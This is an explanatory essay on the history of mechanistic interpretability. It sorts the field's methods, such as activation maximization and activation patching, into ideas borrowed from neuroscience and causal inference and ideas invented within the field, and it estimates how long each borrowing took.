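# Interpretability advances borrowed from other fields and invented within it: a count, with the time each borrowing took

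## What interpretability research studies, and why the origin of its advances matters

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other modern AI. Engineers design a network's learning procedure, but not what it ends up learning. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one part of the field, try to close that gap by recording the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, changing some of them, and observing how the output changes. They can read and overwrite every internal state of an artificial network,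 which is not possible with a brain.

Some of the field's main tools came from neuroscience, statistics, causal inference, signal processing or game theory. Researchers found others by looking at the networks themselves, and they reinvented some without knowing that another field already had them. The number of advances of each kind and the time the borrowed ones took to arrive bear on how the field is likely to progress.

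### The parts of a network

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind of layer, every unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with each input. The activations of a layer with 500 neurons form a vector, a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted mixture of neurons. In a convolutional image network, each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, in effect sliding one pattern detector across it.

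Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix assigns each token a starting vector. From there Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a way of describing the computation that most later work has kept. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that stream and adds its output back, so the vector after layer k is

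xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and mₖ that of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons like those above. Unrolled over n layers, this gives xₙ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₙ + mₙ: the final vector is the token's embedding plus everything that any component has added along the way. (A rescaling step at each layer complicates the picture slightly.) Because the result is a sum, a researcher can ask what each component put into it.

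Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector at that position and each earlier one, and turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. It uses these proportions to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one set of matrices determines which positions the head draws on, and a separate set determines what it carries over from them. The MLP works on each position separately.

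At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The simplest transformer has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, so it must predict the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. After "Barack", for example, it should give "Obama" a high score. Elhage and colleagues noted that every larger transformer keeps this direct path, which often seems to supply word pairs like this one that no general rule of grammar would produce.

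The residual stream is hard to interpret largely for two reasons. First, far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each dimension. Second, nothing in the model's design gives the stream's individual coordinates a meaning, because rotating the stream and all the matrices that touch it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers who inspect the coordinates one at a time therefore have no reason to expect them to be meaningful.

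### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The researchers spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and in one early layer they found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron in the family prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one of these neurons, that neuron responded less and less while the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights of a small replacement network by hand, following their account of how curve detection works, and it behaved much like the original neurons. Three of their seven lines of evidence (natural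 images that excite the neuron, artificial test images, and tuning curves) are classic methods of visual neuroscience, so the work that gave the field its vocabulary was already borrowing from another field.

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Deeper in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights are positive for window features in the upper part of its patch of the image and for wheel features in the lower part, so a person can read the rule "windows above wheels" from the weights. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. Another in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons are the main reason researchers came to think that directions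 are more likely than single neurons to represent features.

Researchers have not fully settled the definitions of features and circuits. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that don't break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human could name them. Barez and colleagues add that changing a feature should change the related behavior, and they allow for features that lie along curved surfaces instead of straight lines. The parts of a circuit also vary, and in transformers they are often whole attention heads or MLP layers. For tracing where ideas came from, it is usually enough to define a feature as a direction and a circuit as a group of connected parts.

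### Three communities

Researchers were studying the internals of small networks well before deep learning. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to the hidden states of a recurrent network. Two of the groups that built the modern field developed in the 2010s, one in computer vision and one in language processing. In vision, Zeiler and Fergus published pictures in 2014 of what the layers of an image network respond to, from edges in the early layers to complex patterns in the later ones. The dominant method in vision soon became the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. The language-processing group formed from about 2016. It began with recurrent networks and turned to transformers as these became dominant, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field. Its members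 trained small classifiers, called probes, to find out what information a layer holds, examined attention patterns, and looked for neurons tied to syntax or sentiment. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference in computational linguistics had a track for the subject.

The third community formed around the Circuits articles, which Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. Several of the researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and in 2021 switched from studying images to studying language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they did not engage with the language researchers already pursuing similar aims. Many newcomers came from outside language research, or outside machine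 learning entirely, because they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers that the older group seldom read. Language researchers complained publicly that old results were being presented as new, and one of them, Jacob Andreas, joked in 2023 about probing being reinvented every year.

### Old ideas or new ones

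That dispute was about reinvention within the field, but reinvention can also happen across fields, over longer periods. An advance is an import if its first authors knowingly took a method, theorem or concept from another discipline. It is a native invention if it came from studying networks and has no identifiable outside source. It is a convergent reinvention if researchers independently arrived at something another field already had, and a mixed case if it has separable parts with different origins. Sorting advances into these categories requires rules of evidence, because a resemblance between two ideas does not prove that one came from the other.

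Interpretability has examples of both borrowed and homegrown advances. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most used tools, to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, and Bereska and Gavves say the mechanistic approach draws on disciplines including physics, neuroscience and systems biology. Other findings came from within the field, such as the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons and at first could not make sense of them. By studying them directly, they worked out that the neurons help locate the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

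Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a reason to think that the field has borrowed too little. Neuroscientists first studied single selective cells, such as cells that respond to faces, then the joint activity of whole populations, and later how that activity changes over time. Researchers on image networks began the same way decades later, by cataloguing neurons that detect objects. In 2018 they learned that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Hu and colleagues take the parallel as a warning. The parallel does not quite show that reading more neuroscience would have saved the time, because some of the catalogued neurons did have causal roles, and only experiments on networks could show which ones.

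Where effort should go depends on the balance between imported and native advances. If most are imports, the scarce skill is recognizing that an idea from another field fits and working out what each of its terms corresponds to inside a network. The next advance may already have been published elsewhere. If most are native, reading more widely will not help much, and progress depends on people (or machines) who look closely at networks and notice what nobody predicted. Many convergent reinventions would mean that the knowledge was available but researchers failed to find it, and also that direct study could reach the same ideas, though the work would be done twice.

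The origin of interpretability's advances particularly matters to forecasters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that interpretability could succeed before AI models become overwhelmingly powerful, so it matters how soon that success might come. The timing depends on what counts as success. Some researchers would settle for tools that help with a specific safety task, while the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger goal of fully understanding how networks work. Anyone who expects AI systems to do much of the remaining research also has to guess which kinds of research they will do well. Existing systems already recombine known tools. The agents in *Mechanist* (2026), for example, form hypotheses and test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. Interpreting unfamiliar evidence seems harder for them, at least in *SAEScientist-Bench*,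 where Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents frequently misinterpreted their own experimental measurements. If so, a field that advances mainly by borrowing from other fields could be automated sooner than one that depends on its own discoveries.

### What the base rate would measure

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a class of similar past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate before considering what is special about the case at hand. If 30 of the last 100 tunnels in a country opened late, a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one will open late is 30 percent. Recombination is progress made by joining existing ideas, here ideas from different fields. "The base rate of recombination" could mean two different things.

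Imports can be measured as a share of all major advances or as a frequency, the number of imports per year. Suppose a field produced 20 advances in ten years and 8 of them were imports. The share is 40 percent and the frequency is 0.8 a year. If the number of researchers then doubled, and imports and other advances both came twice as fast, the frequency would double but the share would stay the same. The share helps predict what kind of work the next advance will probably come from. To estimate how many more imports to expect by 2030, a forecaster needs the frequency and some view of how the amount of research will change.

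The frequency of advances is not enough to predict when full interpretability will be reached, because the date also depends on how many advances are still missing. The nearest precedent has the same problem. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a forum post, describes a model that forecasts the timeline for AI as a whole from the accumulation of fundamental insights rather than from growth in computing power. The Median Group, a research organization, listed past insights, but users of the model have to guess what percentage of all the discoveries has already been made.

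The small sample also makes the share of imports imprecise. With 8 imports out of 20 advances, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 percent, and that assumes the advances are independent, but they build on one another. We also can't estimate from a list of advances how often attempted imports work, because researchers seldom publish the failures. Even if imports make up a high share of the successes, each one may have followed many failed attempts.

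## How to tell borrowing from independent reinvention, and how to date it

The share of advances counted as borrowed depends on a judgment about each one, and two people reading the same pair of papers can disagree about whether the second borrowed from the first. One researcher has argued that interpretability took almost everything from neuroscience and closely related fields, while others see mostly a loose resemblance. Rules of evidence make clear which judgments a count depends on, though they won't end such disputes.

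### The four classes

An advance is a native invention if no other discipline had already published the idea. If another discipline had, the advance is an import when the first interpretability researchers to use the idea took it from that discipline, and a convergent reinvention when they did not. An advance is mixed if its parts fall into different categories.

"Another discipline" here means research on something other than artificial neural networks, such as brains, images, markets or statistical estimates. An idea that network researchers published in the 1980s therefore counts as the field's own, even if everyone had forgotten it. A match with outside work also has to be specific. "Disturb one part and watch the rest" describes experiments in every science, so it can't be borrowed from any one field. Every borrowed method needs some adapting before it works inside a network, so a case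 counts as mixed only if the adaptation would have been an advance on its own.

An advance counts as native because nobody has found an earlier match, so finding one old paper can change its classification to reinvention. An author's recollection can show that an apparent reinvention was an import. Evidence seldom changes a classification in the opposite direction, so a count will tend to include too many native inventions and too few imports. The main exception is ornamental citation, where authors cite a famous predecessor whose work they did not use. This can make a reinvention look like an import.

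### Grading the evidence

Evidence that researchers borrowed an idea comes in six grades, from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | Evidence | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first paper names the outside work as the source of the idea | Counts | Counts |
| 2 | One of its authors had worked in the source field | Does not count | Counts |
| 3 | The paper uses the source field's formulas or technical terms | Does not count | Counts |
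| 4 | An author later testifies that the idea came from there | Does not count | Counts |
| 5 | Someone mentions the outside work as related, usually afterwards, without claiming a debt | Does not count | Does not count |
| 6 | The two ideas resemble each other | Does not count | Does not count |

An acknowledgment in the first paper is the strongest evidence of borrowing, because the authors wrote it while they remembered where the idea came from and had little reason to invent a source that made their work look less original. An author's background shows that someone on the team probably knew the outside work, but not that they used it. Shared formulas are weaker evidence still, since two groups can derive the same equation or take it from the same textbook. A shared technical term, if distinctive, is better evidence than a common formula. Authors' later accounts are less reliable than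 the first paper because authors may misremember, or may have since read the older work and reinterpreted their own in light of it.

Mentions in a related-work section show only that somebody noticed the similarity, and reviewers often ask for them. They are still useful because they point to outside work that a researcher can check against the first paper.

Counting imports under both rules gives a range. The gap between the two totals is the number of advances that count as imports under the lenient rule but as reinventions under the strict one. It measures how much the result depends on incomplete records.

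### Four dates and three lags

Four dates describe how an idea traveled. Let S be the source date, the year in which the idea first appeared in its home field, and E the enabling date, the year from which the relevant kind of network existed. F is the year of first use, when someone first published an application to the inside of such a network, and U is the year of uptake, when the method became common among interpretability researchers. The lags are then

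source lag = F − S

opportunity lag = F − max(S, E)

uptake lag = U − F

The source lag alone exaggerates how slow researchers were. Nobody could have applied a method from 1960 to a transformer before 2017, so the opportunity lag excludes the years before then. When the idea is older than the network, the opportunity lag is F − E, so a dispute about whether the idea dates from 1953 or 1959 does not affect it. A native invention has no source date, so the closest comparable figure is also F − E.

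For F, the date of first public appearance is a fairer measure than the date of a journal or conference version, because much interpretability research came out first as technical reports, preprints or forum posts. U is the least precise of the four, because "common" has no sharp threshold. A workable sign of common use is that people other than the inventors have built the method into shared tools or describe it as standard. All the dates are whole years, so a recorded lag of one year could be anything from a few weeks to nearly two years.

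### A worked example: finding what excites a neuron

Neuroscientists have long characterized a cell by its preferred stimulus, the input that makes it fire most. The classic source is *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), for which Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns of light. They already knew that light covering most of the visual field had little effect on most cortical cells, whereas a small spot in the right place could make a cell respond briskly.

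Their apparatus at first projected small spots directly onto the retina. Hubel recalled in his 1981 Nobel lecture that they made a light spot by sliding in a metal plate with a hole, and a dark one by using a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, reports that in 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they slid in the glass with the dot and the cell, as it quotes Hubel, "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the line that the edge of the glass swept across the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was at a particular angle.

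Fifty years later, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, described a way to find the preferred stimulus of an artificial neuron by calculation. They called it activation maximization. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on an image x, the method looks for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint fixes the overall size of the image, since otherwise larger pixel values alone could increase the activation. Finding the preferred stimulus of a first-layer neuron requires no search. The neuron's activation before the nonlinearity is w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the neuron's list of weights and b is a constant. Among images of size ρ, this is largest when x points in the same direction as w, so the preferred stimulus is a picture of the weights themselves. This shortcut doesn't work for deeper neurons, because nonlinear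 layers lie between them and the image.

For those, Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, computed how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, and moved every pixel a little in the direction that raised it:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. After each step they rescaled the image to the average size of the images in the dataset, and they stopped when the activation rose little. The calculation uses derivatives as network training does, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

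They tested the method on two kinds of deep network, using 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. From nine random starting images, most runs for a given neuron arrived at roughly the same pattern, although the researchers had expected the search to get stuck in different places. In the third layer, some of the patterns looked like partial digits, and on natural images some neurons detected corners. When the researchers fed each pattern to the other neurons in the layer, it mostly excited the neuron they had made it for. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer converged on a single answer.

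#### Import or reinvention?

Erhan and colleagues cite neither Hubel nor Wiesel among their paper's 18 references. Only one reference is mainly about the brain, a 1996 study by Olshausen and Field of how cells in the visual cortex might get their receptive fields, and they cite it because they took their image patches from it. They described activation maximization as new to the best of their knowledge and explained how they arrived at it. The simple approach was to search the dataset for the images that most activated a neuron, but then they would have had to decide how many images to keep and work out what those had in common. They saw no need to restrict the search to existing images, so they turned it into an optimization problem.

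Neuroscience does appear elsewhere in the paper. Erhan and colleagues compared some of their units to "so-called complex cells", a term from Hubel and Wiesel's research. They said they wanted, in part, to check patterns that Lee and colleagues had found in 2008 with a network meant to model V2, an area of the visual cortex. Their conclusion also compared their approach to neuroscientists' analysis of individual neurons, but only to concede that both have limitations.

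Under the strict rule, activation maximization is a convergent reinvention, because the paper contains no statement of debt. Under the lenient rule, the term "complex cells" is third-grade evidence, which makes the method an import. That evidence is thin, since the term describes what some units responded to, not how the researchers found this out. All four authors listed a computer science department as their address, so second-grade evidence would have to come from their earlier training. They probably did not adapt a particular experiment. By 2009, the idea that a neuron stands for whatever excites it was familiar enough that a network researcher could use it without thinking of it as borrowed.

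The gradient search counts as an adaptation because it is how one looks for a preferred stimulus when the neuron is a known mathematical function, so this is not a mixed case.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) made the connection explicit in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, which opens with Hubel and Wiesel's experiment and describes activation maximization as a way to synthesize preferred stimuli. Because they were different authors writing ten years later, their comparison is only grade-five evidence about what happened in 2009. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford page that accompanied a 2010 network paper, gives clearer evidence of a connection. Its reference list includes both Erhan and colleagues' report and a 2006 paper by Berkes and Wiskott on interpreting mathematical functions as receptive fields. The 2006 paper is closer to activation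 maximization than the cat experiments are, but Erhan and colleagues did not cite it either.

#### Dating the example

With Hubel and Wiesel as the source, S is 1959 and F is 2009, so the source lag is 50 years. E is 2006, because Erhan and colleagues used a kind of deep network that, they wrote, nobody had known how to train efficiently until then. That makes the opportunity lag 3 years. The usual enabling date for deep image networks, 2012, would make it minus three years, because those networks came later. Networks with a single hidden layer had existed for decades, but their weights already show what each neuron prefers, so the method became useful only once there were deeper layers to study.

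The result also depends on the kind of network. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) traces the method from those early networks to the final layer of convolutional ones, where Simonyan and colleagues applied it in 2013. The opportunity lag for large convolutional networks was therefore about one year.

Researchers took longer to adopt the method, partly because it worked badly on larger images. Nguyen and colleagues explained that an unconstrained search often produces high-frequency noise that people can't recognize, even when the network classifies it with high confidence as, say, a bell pepper. To avoid this, researchers subtracted a penalty R(x) for unnatural features, such as abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and maximized a(x) − R(x) instead. Nguyen and others later searched over the inputs of a second network trained to generate realistic pictures.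 The results looked much more natural, but the images for a given neuron varied little.

The best date for uptake is probably 2015, when *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* introduced several new penalties, along with free software for applying the method at every layer of a network. In 2017 Olah and colleagues called the method one of the most promising and developed directions in the field, in a passage that *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes. The uptake lag is therefore about six years, or eight if we date uptake to the 2017 statement. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the basic formula almost unchanged.

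The opportunity lag also limits how much wider reading could have helped. If a network researcher had taken the idea directly from Hubel and Wiesel in 2006, interpretability would have had the method at most three years sooner. The penalties that made it practical on large images came from experience with networks.

### Did interpretability inherit its ideas from neuroscience?

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), the interpretability researcher Sharkey made the broadest case for inheritance. Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability has agreed on basic concepts from the start, because it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units, which flourished in the 1980s. Sharkey was responding to people who often describe the field as young and still without such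 agreement.

The concepts on his list are that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, that several representations can be added together on the same neurons, and that simple representations combine into more abstract ones. Among methods, he compared searching a dataset for the inputs that most excite a neuron with Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, and switching off parts of a network with burning or cooling parts of a brain. He also listed sparse coding and dimensionality reduction, two ways of simplifying recordings from many neurons. The two fields also share a standard, since both treat finding a striking neuron as a contribution. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron for Donald Trump.

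Most of this list is grade 6 evidence. Sharkey showed that the ideas are alike and that neuroscientists or connectionists had them first, but he did not trace how they reached the people who first used them on modern networks. The reference list gives little evidence that activation maximization was borrowed. Sparse coding is the strongest item because it is a specific, named technique with its own literature, which a first paper can easily cite.

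One of Sharkey's examples counts against inheritance. Neuroscientists had described cells that respond to mixtures of unrelated things since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". By his account, Nguyen and colleagues first identified such polysemantic neurons in deep artificial networks in 2016, and in 2018 Olah first stressed how much trouble they caused. Sharkey blamed the resulting crisis on the field's failure to import the idea. A field that had taken over the whole outlook of neuroscience would have expected these neurons. With an enabling date of 2012, the source lag was 18 years and the opportunity lag was four.

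Critics can also question whether the ideas came from another field at all. The four concepts date from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers were discussing these ideas together. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in neural network research, worked for a time in a psychology department. The objection is sound for the connectionist half of Sharkey's argument, since connectionists built artificial networks and are therefore part of the field's own history. It is weaker for neuroscience, because computer scientists largely set these ideas aside for decades while neuroscientists kept developing them. A modern researcher could have learned them from either group, and the only way to tell which is to check the citations in each first paper.

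The comparison between ablation in networks and in brains is also weak because ablation is too general to count as an import under the specificity test. Geneticists disable genes and engineers disconnect components, and interpretability researchers would surely have tried removing parts of a network even if nobody had ever studied a brain. Sparse coding is specific enough to pass the test, and so is using dimensionality reduction to look for cycles in a network's activity.

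It is also hard to know what interpretability would look like today if computational neuroscience had never existed. The grades of evidence don't depend on the answer, because they concern what researchers actually drew on. Forecasters still have to consider the question to some extent, because borrowing an idea saves little time if the field would soon have reinvented it. Sharkey claims less here than his main argument suggests. In a discussion under the post, he wrote that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount, and that their field has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas. He also called the framing subjective. Someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call the field pre-paradigmatic.

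Sharkey suggested that interpretability researchers overlooked a 2013 study of recurrent networks by Sussillo and Barak because it was so close to neuroscience. In the same discussion, Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that the study's method works only on recurrent systems and probably could not apply to the convolutional networks that most people were studying. Sharkey accepted the point. An enabling date should therefore be the year when a network that suits the method became available, which may be later than the year when deep networks became common.

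### Rediscovery within the field, and simultaneous discovery

Much of the quarreling over credit in interpretability is within the field, between language-processing researchers and the mechanistic community that followed them into language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe pointed out that popular guides for newcomers often began their account of earlier research on language models in 2021 or 2022, which left out the older community's first five years. One guide credited activation patching, a way of testing a component by swapping in its activations from another input, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

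The overlap went beyond single methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the newer mechanistic community repeating the older one's debates about correlation and causation, and about whether to look for simple features or complex subnetworks. They also noted that language researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018, before these became a main focus of the mechanistic community. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) also included the reply from mechanistic researchers, who argued that their attention to detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka thought the clash eventually pushed both groups to reexamine and combine their methods.

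An idea that passes from one of these communities to the other, or that the second community reinvents, counts as neither an import nor a convergent reinvention. Both groups study the insides of neural networks, often the same models, and differ mainly in where they trained and where they publish. Treating them as separate disciplines would inflate the count, because each method that the newer group rediscovered would appear twice. The date of first use is the earliest in either community. For patching, starting from the 2022 paper would add two years to the lag.

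The two groups' use of patching in 2020 is an example of what sociologists of science call multiple discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist and enough capable people are working with them. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He argued that many discoveries that seem to be one person's work would have been made by several people if the others had not stopped when they saw the first announcement.

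Interpretability has the conditions that Ogburn and Thomas described. Researchers work on the same few published models, read the same recent results and can run an experiment in days, so two groups will often reach the same idea within months. This isn't evidence that one copied the other. Their results count as one advance, dated by whichever group published first. Nor is it evidence of borrowing when a paper in another field appears only a year or two before its match in interpretability, since both may be responses to the same recent development. An idea published in another field decades earlier is different, because anyone who knew of it could have used it as soon as a suitable network existed.

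## Activation patching, from causal inference

Activation patching tests whether one part of a network contributes to a particular answer. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect and lead the model to different answers. A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second prompt but replaces one activation with the saved one from the same place. The later layers compute as usual. If the output moves toward the first prompt's answer, the copied activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

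Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behavior of interest "clean" and the other one "corrupted", and they can copy activations in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behavior. If a corrupted activation destroys the behavior in the clean run, the model was relying on what the patch replaced.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the logic with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, holds the subtotal at some location L, and then adds z. To test this, researchers copy the activation at L from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), which would otherwise output 6. If L holds the subtotal, the network should compute 9 + 3 and output 12. An output of 6 would mean that L plays no part, and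 15 would mean that it carries the whole sum. But a location that held x + z would also give 12, because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs.

### Pearl's indirect effect

The calculation comes from causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data, mostly data about people. Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find out how much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin, Pearl proposed a thought experiment: withhold the drug, but give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken while on it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin. Pearl called this change the natural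 indirect effect. Aspirin is the mediator, the variable through which the drug acts. In symbols,

NIE = E[Y(x\*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*)]

Each term has an exact counterpart in a patching experiment.

| Term | Drug trial | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| x\* | No drug | The prompt of the run that receives the patch |
| x | Drug | The prompt of the run that supplies the activation |
| Z(x) | The aspirin a patient would take on the drug | The saved activation |
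| Y(x\*) | Recovery without the drug | The output of the receiving run, unpatched |
| Y(x\*, Z(x)) | Recovery without the drug but with that aspirin | The output of the patched run |
| E | Average over patients | Average over pairs of prompts |

The natural direct effect is, conversely, the effect of giving the drug while holding each patient's aspirin intake at its level before the drug. The direct and indirect effects add up to the drug's total effect in a linear system, but not necessarily in a nonlinear one. The standard methods of the time covered only linear systems. In a book published a year earlier, Pearl had still regarded the indirect effect as having no operational meaning. The new definition also worked for nonlinear systems, which include neural networks.

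The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had analyzed direct effects in a similar way in 1992. They also saw that an experimenter would have to test the same people twice, once with the treatment and once without. Pearl therefore spent much of the paper on the assumptions under which data from separate groups can replace that impossible experiment. Interpretability researchers needed only the definition, because they can run a network on the same prompt as many times as they like.

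### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply the definition to the inside of a transformer, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They looked for the parts of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that link occupations to genders. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

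To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead. If that alone moved the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1. They divided by the baseline because the ratio varies widely between sentences. Pearl had listed this proportional difference as an alternative to subtraction.

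Vig and colleagues ran the neuron experiments on 2,873 sentences, made by putting 169 occupations into 17 templates. The average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was 0.12 in a copy of the small model with random weights, so the bias came from training. Patching about 4 percent of the small model's neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and more than half of that 4 percent were in the embedding or the first layer.

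They tested attention heads on longer sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming". Ten of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten that the researchers had picked for their large contributions could match the total even though the others also had effects, which partly canceled out.

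Patching neurons one at a time could miss some that matter only in combination. When Vig and colleagues patched the small model's neurons separately and added up the effects, they got 4.0, against 112.3 for patching them all at once, so the neurons evidently reinforce one another. The heads behaved more independently, and their separate effects added up to within about 11 percent of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2.

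Activation patching is an import on the strongest grade of evidence, because Vig and colleagues introduced their method as causal mediation analysis and cited Pearl for it. The source dates from 2001 and the first use from 2020, so the source lag is 19 years, or 28 if the idea is dated to Robins and Greenland. The opportunity lag is three years either way, because transformers date from 2017. It would be eight years if we counted from the deep image networks of 2012, which fit the definition equally well.

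*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history of causal methods in interpretability, traces the origins of activation patching further back, to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 defined causal dependence by what would have happened if the cause had been absent. His definition is too general to pass the specificity test, because it underlies almost any experiment. Mueller and colleagues also list earlier interventions on networks. In 2018 Giulianelli and others used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states, and in 2019 Bau and others forced neurons on or off in image generators. Neither group set an activation to the value it would have had on another input, which is the step that activation patching took from Pearl.

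### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

In April 2020, the same month as Vig and colleagues' paper, Geiger, Richardson and Potts described the same operation in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, calling it an "interchange intervention". They cited Vig and colleagues but used the swap to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, whereas Vig and colleagues used it to measure how much a component matters.

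The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are holding flowers" implies that they are holding plants, but with "not" in both sentences the implication runs the other way. A simple algorithm can solve such problems. It works out which of the two differing words is more general, stores the result, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". The researchers asked whether BERT, another early transformer, stored this result in a vector. If so, replacing that vector with one from another sentence pair should flip the model's answer when the words in that pair have the opposite relation, and leave it unchanged when they have the same relation.

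They sampled 36 locations, chose the most promising, which was in the third layer, and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of their 2,678 examples. They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which every swap had the predicted result. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million. BERT therefore did something like the algorithm on those examples. But the largest group was less than 4 percent of the dataset, though the search could have missed larger ones.

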